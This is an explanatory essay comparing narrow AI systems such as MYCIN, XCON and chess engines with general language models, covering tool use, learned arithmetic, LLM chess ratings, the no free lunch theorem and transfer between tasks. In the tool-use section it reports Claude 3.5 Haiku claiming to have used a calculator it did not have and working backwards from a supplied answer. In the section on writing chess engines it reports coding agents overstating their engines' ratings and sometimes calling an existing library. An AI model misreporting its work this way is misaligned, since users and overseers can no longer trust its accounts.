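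Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer program was involved. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it was equivalent to their own or was a reasonable alternative.

| Source of the prescriptions | Share of ratings that were "acceptable" |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% |
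| Research fellow | 60% |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% |
| Average of the five Stanford specialists | 55.5% |
| Resident | 45% |
| Medical student | 30% |

MYCIN also covered every treatable organism, whereas the student failed to do so in three cases. But MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases are too few to establish that it was better. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of a book on MYCIN, concludes more cautiously that the judges disagreed with the program no more often than with the Stanford experts. The judges also disagreed with each other, which is why even the top score was only 65%.

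Yu and colleagues attribute the result partly to the program's thoroughness. A doctor has to think of a rare disease to recognise it, but MYCIN checked the risk factors for every kind of meningitis covered by its rules. In one case, the patient had had a headache and other neurological symptoms for a week before entering hospital, which was a subtle clue to tuberculous meningitis.

MYCIN reasoned in seconds, but consulting it was slow because the doctor had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that doctors would rather phone a specialist. The researchers never tested the program on hospital wards as planned, and they largely stopped developing its knowledge of infections in 1978.

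### XCON and the cost of keeping rules up to date

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used the expert system XCON daily to work out which parts a customer's computer needed and how they fitted together. A typical order had about 90 components, and DEC had tried and failed to write a conventional program for the task. By 1986, XCON had processed about 80,000 orders with a reported accuracy of 95 to 98%. The usual estimate is that it saved DEC $25 million a year.

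XCON's rules described DEC's products, which kept changing. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that XCON grew to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, which at that size meant more than eight a day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC developed a new rule language to rewrite it.

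In principle, rules should be easy to maintain. Van Melle says that programmers could add, delete or modify individual MYCIN rules without drastically affecting its overall performance. XCON's history suggests that this gets harder as a rule base grows. Even in 1976, when MYCIN had only a few hundred rules, Jan Aikins of the MYCIN team wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without making the program worse.

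### How a chess engine chooses a move

A chess engine combines an exact method with estimates. It has three main parts:

- A **move generator** lists the legal moves in a position.
- An **evaluation function** gives a position a score, such as +1 if the engine's side is better by about a pawn.
- A **search** looks several moves ahead and assumes that each side will choose the move that is best for it.

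Suppose the engine is comparing moves A and B. If it plays A, the opponent has two replies, which lead to positions with scores of +1 and +3. The opponent will choose the first, so A is worth +1. If it plays B, the first reply the engine examines leads to a score of −2. B can therefore be worth no more than −2, and the engine can reject it without examining the other replies.

This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, reduces the number of positions the engine examines without changing the score of the best move. With about 35 legal moves in each position, looking three moves ahead for both sides means examining 35⁶ positions, or about 1.8 billion. If the engine examines the best moves first, pruning cuts this to about 86,000.

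Engines cannot search most games to the end, so they have to stop at some point and estimate who is winning. The search is exact, but its result is only as accurate as these estimates.

In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. IBM had built 480 chips specifically to generate moves and evaluate positions, which let the machine examine about 200 million positions per second. Grandmasters also helped prepare its opening moves.

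On an ordinary desktop computer, Stockfish, one of today's strongest chess engines, examines fewer positions per second than Deep Blue did, yet it is far stronger. Rating lists for chess engines have put recent versions above 3,600. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. A 700-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 98%, but the gap is only approximate because engines and people seldom play each other.

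Much of the improvement comes from better judgement about which positions are good and which moves are worth examining. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself for less than a day. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, while the version of Stockfish it faced examined 70 million. Yet AlphaZero lost only 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, according to *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, a forum post about artificial narrow intelligence (ANI).

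The chess engine Stockfish combines a search designed by people with a small neural network, added in 2020, that evaluates positions, and it owes its strength to both. One online commenter took its dominance since then as a sign that human chess knowledge still matters. Another replied that the network had replaced the knowledge experts had written by hand, which is true of the evaluation but not of the search.

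### Why these systems fail outside their scope

If someone adds 3 miles to 5 kilometres on a calculator, it shows 8. Its circuit receives only the numbers, so it can't detect a mistake about units. Leaving out the units also makes the circuit simple and fast.

MYCIN had a rule that male patients are not pregnant. But when John McCarthy entered that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, which surrounds a fetus, the program accepted the answer. No one had written a rule connecting amniotic fluid with the patient's sex. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would have killed the bacteria, but a patient with severe cholera can die of dehydration within hours.

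McCarthy (1996) traces this weakness to the form of the rules. People know that colliding objects often make a noise, and they can use that fact to make a noise, avoid one or explain one. A rule contains a fact only as part of one procedure. The program can therefore go straight to the few rules relevant to its current question, but it cannot use the same fact for a purpose the programmers did not foresee.

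Chess engines show the same connection between speed and brittleness. A chessboard has 64 squares and modern processors handle 64 bits at a time, so Stockfish can store the positions of all the white pawns as a single number, with one bit for each square. It can then move every pawn forward in one operation. A board of 100 squares would not fit in 64 bits. If two players agreed to count stalemate as a win, Stockfish would still treat it as a draw until a programmer changed the code.

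An engine can also be weaker than expected in unusual positions of its own game. The forum post estimates, from ratings rather than an actual match, that a grandmaster should reliably beat AlphaZero if AlphaZero starts without its queen. Some engines do better than this estimate suggests. Developers have trained versions of Leela, an engine similar to AlphaZero, to play with such handicaps, because ordinary engines assume perfect replies and so do little to set traps.

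Researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in a leading engine for the board game Go. It found that the engine failed to protect large groups of stones that formed a ring. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, copied this strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a top engine. That engine had learned from millions of games, but presumably very few in which anyone tried this. So a system can be superhuman against ordinary opponents and still fail in its own domain.

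### Four sources of advantage

The speed and accuracy of narrow systems come from four sources, which contribute differently to each system.

| Source | Calculator | MYCIN | Chess engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital hardware | Essential | Helpful, but typing was slow | Essential |
| An exact algorithm for a formal problem | Yes | No | Yes for the search, no for the evaluation |
| Data and design devoted to one domain | A circuit for arithmetic | About 500 medical rules | Search and evaluation made for chess |
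| No need to decide what the problem is | The user enters the sum | The user brings a suspected infection | The rules define winning |

The same digital processor can run a chess engine, a payroll program or a language model, so digital hardware does not require a system to be narrow. Deep Blue's special chips are an exception because they could only be used for chess.

Exact algorithms work only on formal problems, which have precise rules for what counts as a correct answer. Addition is formal, but choosing a treatment for meningitis is not, and according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, nobody can prove MYCIN's conclusions correct. Each algorithm is narrow, but a system that contains thousands of them, or can call them as tools, doesn't have to be narrow.

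When data and design are devoted to one domain, only the specialised part of the system has to be narrow. The MYCIN team removed the medical rules from their program and reused the rest, under the name EMYCIN, for electronics, tax advice and software consulting. The method of reasoning was therefore fairly general, but each new subject needed its own rules. The method could weigh the evidence for each organism on MYCIN's fixed list of 120, but it was poorly suited to planning or to monitoring a patient whose condition kept changing. A general system could combine many specialised parts, including models as narrow as those that predict the weather or the shapes of proteins, but someone would have to build or train each part.

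A narrow system does not have to decide what the problem is, and this is the only one of its advantages that requires the whole system to be narrow. The user decides instead, using common sense, as McCarthy observed of MYCIN. Comparisons between people and narrow systems usually leave out this contribution. In the study of MYCIN, doctors had already examined the patients, ordered the tests and written down what seemed relevant before the program or the specialists saw the cases. A general system that had to do all this itself would lose that advantage, however fast its hardware.

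## Which of these advantages a general system can acquire

Fast hardware does not give a program any particular skill. A word processor can't play chess, even if it runs on the same laptop as a chess engine. Similarly, the LessWrong post on digital intelligence and maths warns that a digital mind might have to learn arithmetic as awkwardly as people do. The post suggests that people learn their first sums by visual pattern matching and later store the answers as a look-up table in verbal memory. It doesn't attribute this awkwardness to neurons, since the rare people who calculate extremely fast also have neurons and probably use better methods.

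One commenter replied that people are excellent at maths, because the brain works out in an instant how to throw a ball through a hoop. This example supports the post's argument more than it weakens it, because the thrower can't use whatever the brain computes during a throw to solve an equation on paper. Similarly, a mind running on a processor may be unable to use any of the billions of exact additions the processor performs.

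Other commenters thought the weakness would not last. One wrote that addition is hard for neural networks to learn, but that they can end up much better at it than people. Some would give the AI a calculator, and another suggested that an AI able to change its own code would be like a programmer with a computer. A general system could therefore learn a narrow skill inside its network, call a tool that has the skill, or write a specialist program.

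### Learning arithmetic inside the network

A language model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. The processor gets practically all of them right, but these operations only run the network. When someone asks the model for a sum, its answer depends on what the network learned in training and can be wrong.

Anthropic's researchers traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity that respond to a particular property of the text. Two sets of features worked in parallel:

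1. One set dealt with rough sizes. It treated the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60, and arrived at a sum near 92.
2. The other dealt only with last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5, which the model had memorised.
3. The network combined the two results. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but had learned to add in a different way.

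The LessWrong post had predicted something like this, including the look-up table. The learned method has an advantage over a calculator's circuit because the model can use it even when nobody has asked it to add. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a period of about 39 minutes would end if it began at minute 6. It was active again when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering started from 1959, which was 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

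Other networks add numbers using geometry. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that three medium-sized language models represent numbers partly as positions on circles, like the hands of a clock. On a dial marked 0 to 9, a hand that starts at 6 and moves forward 9 marks stops at 5, the last digit of their sum, 15.

#### Accuracy by number of digits

Multiplication is harder, because every digit of one number has to be multiplied by every digit of the other. Two three-digit numbers require 9 small products, and two fifteen-digit numbers require 225. If a system gets each product right 99% of the time, it gets all 9 right about 91% of the time, but all 225 only about 10% of the time. Reliable long multiplication therefore requires a very low error rate at each step.

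*Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an early measurement in which GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right but only 4% of four-digit ones. When models have to answer immediately, most now get more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right, but leading models still fail at five-digit ones, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026).

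Small models remain much weaker. *Close enough?* (2026) reports accuracy of 66.6% for numbers of one or two digits and 26.5% for three-digit numbers. When the tens digit was wrong, it was still correctly odd or even 94% of the time, compared with about 45% by chance, though not every model showed this pattern. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that accuracy falls as carries accumulate, and that a small change in the numbers can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

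Writing out the steps helps. Patil and colleagues told seven models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, to show their steps. The smaller models failed at four digits, while the stronger ones stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight digits. All of them failed at fifteen digits, even though the test accepted any answer within 0.5% of the correct one. Newer models probably do better, since their developers train them to reason at length.

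A network can also learn an exact method. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes models that learned multiplication from examples, only some of which showed the working. When only a tenth or a quarter of the examples showed it, accuracy stayed close to zero in the first stage of training, then rose to 100% in the next stage, when the researchers rewarded correct answers. But a network that writes out long multiplication runs through all its parameters for every token, so it is still far slower than a multiplication circuit.

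### Playing chess without an engine

Chess is a harder skill, and language models were bad at it until recently. *LLM Chess* (2025) ranked more than 50 models by their games against an opponent that moved at random. In *ChessArena* (2026), none of 13 models beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates human amateurs, and some lost to random play.

Newer models have done better than those results. The table gives figures from chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a website where models play one another and engines whose ratings on the chess site Lichess are known. Each range has a 95% chance of containing the true rating.

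| Player | Rating | Range | Games | Legal moves at first attempt | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% | $0.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% | at least $1.58 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% | about $2.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (2023) | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | 99.6% | $0.04 |

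The models receive the position and the earlier moves as text. Chessbenchllm gives them one more try after an illegal move, and they forfeit the game if they make another. At Fable 5.2's rate, a model would make about one illegal first attempt in a 60-move game. An engine makes none because it chooses from a list of legal moves.

Gemini 4 Carbon's rating corresponds to about 2130 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. That is better than most club players but well below a grandmaster. Eubos, a conventional engine far weaker than Stockfish, has won 63 of its 64 games on the site and drawn the other. So running on similar hardware does not make the most capable general systems play like chess engines. According to *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), Stockfish searches through millions of positions, while language models use pattern recognition to narrow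 down the possibilities, which is closer to how people play.

The ratings are rough. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, also tied their scale to Lichess ratings but used a different set-up and opponents. They rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, close to chessbenchllm's 2178, but GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, far above chessbenchllm's 1587. Chessbenchllm's creator also expects models to do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting a weakness.

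A more capable general model is not always better at chess. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which answers without written reasoning, has a higher rating on the site than GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable model released almost three years later. The older model had probably seen many game records in training. Reasoning effort can matter even more than the choice of model, since Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1963 with high effort and 623 with medium effort.

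### Calling a tool

A model that needs exact arithmetic does not have to learn it. Suppose someone asks an AI system what 48,317 tickets would cost at $92.64 each:

1. The model recognises that it needs an exact product and that it has a calculator.
2. It writes the call as text, such as 48317 * 92.64.
3. The harness, the software around the model, runs the calculation and adds the result, 4476086.88, to the text that the model reads.
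4. The model checks whether the result is plausible. At $90 each, 50,000 tickets would cost $4.5 million, so it is.
5. The model answers that the tickets would cost $4,476,086.88.

For longer tasks, the system repeats a loop of planning, using a tool and reflecting on the result, as Acher and Jézéquel (2026) explain in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*

The calculator does only the third step, and the model can go wrong at any of the others. It may not recognize that it needs a tool, or may not have one. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that involved the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had none, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation inside the network. When they included an answer that a person had supposedly worked out by hand, the model worked backwards from that answer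 to find steps that would produce it.

The model may also enter the wrong numbers. If it leaves out the decimal point in the price, the result will be a hundred times too large, and the check in step 4 should catch the mistake. But if it types 92.46 instead of 92.64, the result will be $4,467,389.82, which looks as plausible as the correct figure. The model's rough arithmetic is a useful check, but it can't catch every error that matters.

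Calling a calculator also takes time. A processor multiplies two numbers in about a billionth of a second. A model that writes 60 tokens per second needs half a second to write a 30-token call, and the harness adds more time. An AI system that uses a calculator properly can match its accuracy, but it is hundreds of millions of times slower at a single multiplication. It can regain most of the speed by writing a short program that does a million calculations in one call, if it knows in advance which calculations it needs.

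#### A closer connection

Some people imagine that an AI could have a calculator or chess engine as part of its mind. Bhaskar and colleagues built something similar by joining a 3-billion-parameter language model to a network from the chess engine Leela. The network has 240 million parameters and chooses moves without search. Extra layers let the language model draw on Leela's internal activity, rather than receive its preferred move as text.

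The researchers first trained these connecting layers with questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check. They then trained the combined system, QUEEN, to explain its choice of move. In seven further rounds, it analysed the positions its best moves led to and learned from explanations that combined these analyses. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the Lichess median of 2730 for grandmasters. An early version without the chess network lost every game.

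In positions with at least five good moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela's 54% of the time, so it does not just repeat Leela's choice. But it is still weaker than Leela alone, so some of the skill is lost in the connection. The connection adds the ability to explain moves in words, but even this ability is uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts and gave its own explanations 3.61, although a model may be biased when it judges its own work.

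### Writing a specialist program

A general system can also build the tool it needs. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), a language model turns the rules of a game into a Python program that lists the legal moves, works out the position after each one and detects when the game is over. A standard search algorithm then uses this program to look ahead. As long as the program is correct, the system never makes an illegal move.

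*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) tested this method on Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to get four in a row. The model's program, combined with search, won 29 games to 1 against the same model playing directly, and all the paper's experiments cost about $2. But a program can pass every check of its predictions and still lose, because predicting a game accurately is different from playing it well.

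Acher and Jézéquel asked coding agents to write complete chess engines without giving them any chess knowledge. The agents used Anthropic and OpenAI models from before the summer of 2026 and produced 34 engines in 17 programming languages. The best engines were rated 1900 to 2100. Two of the models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are rated only about 1150 to 1175 on chessbenchllm, where they choose the moves themselves. The two rating scales differ and the rating for Opus 4.6 comes from only five games, but the gap is more than 700 points.

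A system can build a better chess player than itself, because a programmer who can write a search through millions of positions doesn't need to know which moves are good. Deep Blue's engineers built a machine that beat Kasparov, though they could not have beaten him themselves. The agents' training data also helped them a lot, because people have documented chess programming thoroughly. Acher and Jézéquel found that the agents wrote new code but reproduced the same familiar design in every language. Stockfish is free and far better than the agents' engines, so it would suit anyone who only wanted a strong engine.

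The agents were less good at judging what they had built. They arranged test games without being asked, but overestimated their engines' ratings by 200 to 1,100 points. They played too few games, with too little time per move. An error of 1,100 points makes an engine that loses almost every game look like a respectable opponent. Agents also use these estimates to decide whether a change has helped and when to stop, so the error can make them stop too early. In a few cases, the agent called an existing chess library instead of implementing chess itself.

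*StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) sets a similar task for the video game StarCraft. Each model has one hour to write a program that plays the game, with tools to compile its code, play practice games and read reports of what happened. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are practically tied for the lead among the models. McPheeters sets the result of Stardust, the best human-written program for the contest, as a score of 100.

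In all these cases, the rules are fixed and a computer can tell who has won. A system building its own MYCIN would have neither advantage. It could train a specialized network on patients' records if it had enough of them, but the eight specialists who judged MYCIN often disagreed about the right treatment. The network would learn from disagreements like these too, and nobody could measure its accuracy by having it play thousands of games.

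### People have calculators too

A general AI that gets its narrow skills from tools has no advantage in accuracy over people who use the same tools. An accountant with a spreadsheet gets the same total as an AI with one. Comparing an AI that has a calculator with a person who doesn't shows only that calculators are useful.

The remaining differences are in how people and AI systems use tools. A person has to turn a thought into keystrokes, wait, and read the result from a screen. One commenter on the LessWrong post thought a direct connection to the tool would be like typing faster and would rarely matter. Whether that is true depends on how often the work switches between judgement and calculation.

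Suppose a project needs 10,000 calculations, and a person takes 10 seconds to enter each one and read the result, while an AI takes one second. If all the calculations are known from the start, both can put them into one program, and the difference almost disappears. If each result has to be interpreted before the next calculation can be chosen, the person spends almost 28 hours just operating the calculator, and the AI spends less than three. The AI then has a substantial advantage if it interprets the results as well as the person does.

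AI also has an advantage in bandwidth, the amount of information that can pass between user and tool. A person who consults a chess engine sees a few moves and a score, while a model can read a long table of results in seconds. A connection like QUEEN's can carry far more, since Leela has 15 layers, each with 1,024 numbers per square, which comes to almost a million numbers for one position. But more bandwidth is useful only if the receiver can use it well. A grandmaster can do very well with the engine's few moves, and QUEEN plays worse than Leela despite the connection.

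Using a specialist system also usually costs less for an AI than for a person. At $30 an hour, ten seconds of a person's time costs about 8 cents. The few dozen tokens in a simple call normally cost well under a cent, although the AI may have to process a long session again before each call, which can cost more than the call. The largest savings come from using a specialist instead of reasoning through every case. GPT-6 Astra costs at least $1.58 per game of chess. According to Acher and Jézéquel, an engine in a mainstream programming language typically costs between $2 and $30 to build, so even a $30 engine would pay for itself after about 19 games.

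The ability to write new tools is probably the most important difference. Most people can't program, and those who can would need days or weeks to write a chess engine. This is a large disadvantage for a person working alone, but people can also ask a coding agent to write the engine and then use it themselves. They may improve the result, since Acher and Jézéquel conclude that agents still need human guidance to measure an engine's strength reliably. As agents get better at testing their own work, people will have less to add.

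A general system can thus use tools to acquire every advantage of narrow systems except having the problem defined for it. In the ticket example, an AI that does the whole job also has to find out whether buyers returned any of the 48,317 tickets.

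## Whether generality costs performance

A general system has to divide its training, memory and computing time among many tasks, which might make it worse at each task than a system of the same size built only for that task. It can avoid this problem by calling a specialist program as a tool, but only because the specialist then does the work. The no free lunch theorem, from the 1990s, seems to prove that generality must reduce performance.

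### The no free lunch theorem

There are four functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of two inputs, A and B. A learner sees a function's output for A and has to guess its output for B. It can repeat the output it saw, reverse it, always guess 0 or always guess 1.

| Outputs for A and B | Repeat | Reverse | Always 0 | Always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 0, 1 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
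| 1, 0 | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 1, 1 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Each rule is right for two of the four functions. The only other option is to choose among the rules at random, so no learner can do better than 50% on average.

David Wolpert proved the general version in 1996. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all problems with two possible answers. As in the small case, this is because for every function that fits the examples seen so far, another fits them equally well but gives the opposite answer to the next question.

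The result depends on counting all functions equally. If 80% of the problems a learner meets have the same output for A and B, repeating is right 80% of the time and reversing only 20%. Equal weights are an assumption too, and *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that they make the training data worthless as evidence about new cases. In the table, half of the functions with output 0 for A also have output 0 for B, so seeing the output for A doesn't help predict the output for B.

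Goldblum and colleagues connect this to compression. Almost all long strings of answers have no pattern, so patternless data dominate the theorem's average. But when the researchers used neural networks to compress the answers in real data sets, the results were mostly far shorter than random answers would allow. They also converted tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks generalised well, even though the tables had no spatial structure.

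The theorem implies that a learner needs some assumption about which patterns are likely, and that no learner is best at every conceivable problem. A preference for simple patterns may work for chemistry, law and chess, so the theorem doesn't imply that each needs a different assumption. The theorem doesn't favour specialists either, because a specialised learner's average over all possible problems is also 50%.

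A general system can also choose among specialised methods by testing them. Suppose it trains 1,000 learners and tries each on the same 10,000 examples that it kept out of training. By a standard formula that Goldblum and colleagues use, we can be 95% confident that the winner's true error rate exceeds its measured rate by no more than

√((ln 1,000 + ln 20) / 20,000) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. For one learner picked in advance, the figure is 1.2 points. Having a thousand options therefore adds only about one point of uncertainty, and the best option may be far more than one point better than the average. The larger cost is the computing time needed to train a thousand learners, which the theorem doesn't consider at all.

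### The argument from limited resources

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, cite the no free lunch theorem, but their argument from limited resources is better. If a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. They compare this to ecology, where an organism with traits for many environments never has the ideal combination for any one. They also note that planning in arbitrary environments can be intractable in the worst case, whereas a specialist can exploit the structure of the few environments it handles.

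They think people are specialists too. Evolution made us good at walking and recognising objects, which are easy for us and hard for computers. We seem general to ourselves only because we can't perceive our blind spots. They say even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can play far better.

Carlsen is a poor example of how generality reduces performance, though. He has devoted much of his life to chess and still loses to engines, so breadth can't be the main reason. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun himself says people lose because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

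The argument about energy is valid for infinitely many unrelated tasks, but real tasks are finite in number and related. Suppose ten tasks each require 100 units of training, 70 of which teach things all ten have in common, such as grammar and elementary logic. Ten specialists need 1,000 units in total, while one general system needs 70 + 10 × 30 = 370.

Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that a specialist given all 370 units would do even better at its one task. That is plausible if extra training keeps improving performance on that task. But specialists seldom get the same budget as general models, because a general model can earn money from customers with thousands of different needs.

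They propose aiming for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead of artificial general intelligence. Such a system could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. This is more practical than testing an endless list of skills, but speed alone is misleading because a system that has already practised a similar task will learn a new one quickly. Chollet's measure takes prior knowledge into account for this reason. They also don't define what makes a task useful.

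Goldfeder and colleagues' measure may even favour breadth. A system with extensive general knowledge usually has less to learn when given a new task, and they themselves recommend training on unlabelled data to acquire "generic knowledge". An AI that could quickly learn to fold either proteins or laundry would score very well on their measure, although their slogan is that these should be jobs for different AIs.

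### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun stated the same view more bluntly on a podcast in 2025, calling the idea of general intelligence "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence is success across all computable environments, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. Hassabis considers a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models come close to this. He added that it is amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess at all.

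Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general in these senses. Even if a brain could compute anything in theory, it has finite memory, time and attention, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is certainly true. A complete list of answers for a function of forty yes-or-no inputs has about a trillion entries, and most such functions have no shorter description, so nobody could learn one of them.

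But this answer has the same weakness as the no free lunch theorem, because it counts every arbitrary table of answers as a problem an intelligent being should handle. The problems people want to solve, such as curing diseases and predicting the weather, have patterns. The fraction of all possible functions that people can learn is therefore a poor measure of how general their intelligence is.

Hassabis's definition is also too weak, because a 1980s home computer with unlimited memory and time could run any learning program and would therefore count as general. His remark about inventing chess is better evidence, since it concerns what people have done with limited time and memory.

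The Decoder reports that Hassabis accepts the practical point of the no free lunch theorem, that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. LeCun and his co-authors accept that people can learn an impressive range of skills. Much of their dispute is therefore about the word "general". How much performance a system loses by being broad is a separate question that depends on what happens when one system learns several tasks.

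### Transfer and interference

An adjustment to a neural network's parameters that improves performance on one task can also improve performance on another, which is called transfer, or worsen it, which is called interference or "negative transfer".

A network with a single parameter is enough to show both. Suppose the best value of the parameter is 1.0 for one task and 1.1 for another, and we measure error as the squared distance from the best value. With few examples, training on one task alone misses the best value by a random amount, with an average squared error of 0.04. Training on both tasks doubles the data, which halves this random error to 0.02. But the parameter now settles around 1.05, which is 0.05 from each best value and adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the error. The total is 0.0225, which is below 0.04, so sharing helps.

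| Best values for the two tasks | Examples | Error with separate training | Error with shared training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.1 | Few | 0.04 | 0.0225 |
| 1.0 and 1.1 | Many | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 1.0 and 3.0 | Few | 0.04 | 1.02 |

Sharing a parameter between tasks helps when the tasks are similar and examples are scarce. With plenty of examples, a model trained on a single task has little random error left to remove, so even a small compromise between tasks adds more error than sharing removes. When the tasks are very different, sharing greatly increases error. A second parameter would solve this by giving each task its own. Real networks have billions of parameters, so they can share some between tasks and reserve others, but a network of any fixed size can still have too few.

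Transfer is part of the reason that a model trained mainly on text could compress photographs better than PNG. Interference occurred when Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, trained Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with nine billion parameters, to work with proteins. Its accuracy on 350 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, fell from 77.4% to 70.3%. A quarter of the training data was general text. When they reduced this share to 15%, accuracy fell another five points and the model became no better at predicting protein structures. So gaining skill with proteins does not fully explain the loss, and a better mixture of data might have reduced it.

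### Specialisation inside a general model

Many large language models limit interference with a design called a mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them:

1. The router gives each expert a score for the current token.
2. It sends the token to the expert or experts with the highest scores, often only one or two.
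3. The layer combines their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.
4. During training, the router and the chosen experts improve together, so each expert gets better at the tokens it usually receives.

If a layer has 64 experts with 100 million parameters each, it stores 6.4 billion parameters but may use only 200 million of them for any one token. The model can therefore hold much more knowledge without a matching increase in computation, although it needs enough memory for all the experts.

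The name is somewhat misleading, because the experts need not correspond to subjects such as medicine or law. In 2024, the developers of Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer, examined its routing and found no obvious division by topic. The routing seemed to depend more on the form of the text, such as the indentation in computer code.

Goldfeder and colleagues see such models as an acknowledgement that uniform generality does not work. They predict that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will not match the best protein specialist unless it "internally recovers specialization". This exception makes their claim hard to refute, since they could attribute any general model's success to specialised parts inside it. They also concede the point that matters most for the argument about general AI, which is that if one system can contain enough specialised parts, users can have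 both breadth and top performance without knowing how the system divides the work.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods that make good use of more computation eventually beat methods based on human knowledge of the subject. In chess, for example, many researchers had tried to program a human understanding of the game, but Deep Blue won through massive search.

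Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Sutton and see no conflict between his argument and specialization, although people often treat it as an argument for general systems. They distinguish a developer's knowledge of a domain from a system's concentration on it. As computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess without studying human games, but the network that played chess could do nothing else.

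The distinction is sound, but Sutton's lesson can still favour general models indirectly. If performance depends mostly on computation, the best-funded systems have an advantage, and today those are usually general models. Whether this advantage outweighs the benefit of concentrating on a single domain is an empirical question.

### Competitive programming

OpenAI made one of the clearest comparisons in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It began with o1, a general model that reasons at length before answering, and built a specialised version called o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The specialisation had two parts. OpenAI gave the model extra training on programming problems, and its researchers designed a strategy for choosing which solutions to submit:

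1. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem.
2. It also wrote 256 test inputs, and the system grouped together programs that gave the same outputs on all of them.
3. The system ranked the groups, using a learned score and the results of tests.
4. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest parts.

OpenAI then tested o3, a later general model that used no human-designed programming strategy. The table shows ratings in simulated contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming website.

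| System | Codeforces rating | Share of competitors it outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that failed public tests | 2092 | 96% |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 98% |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8% |

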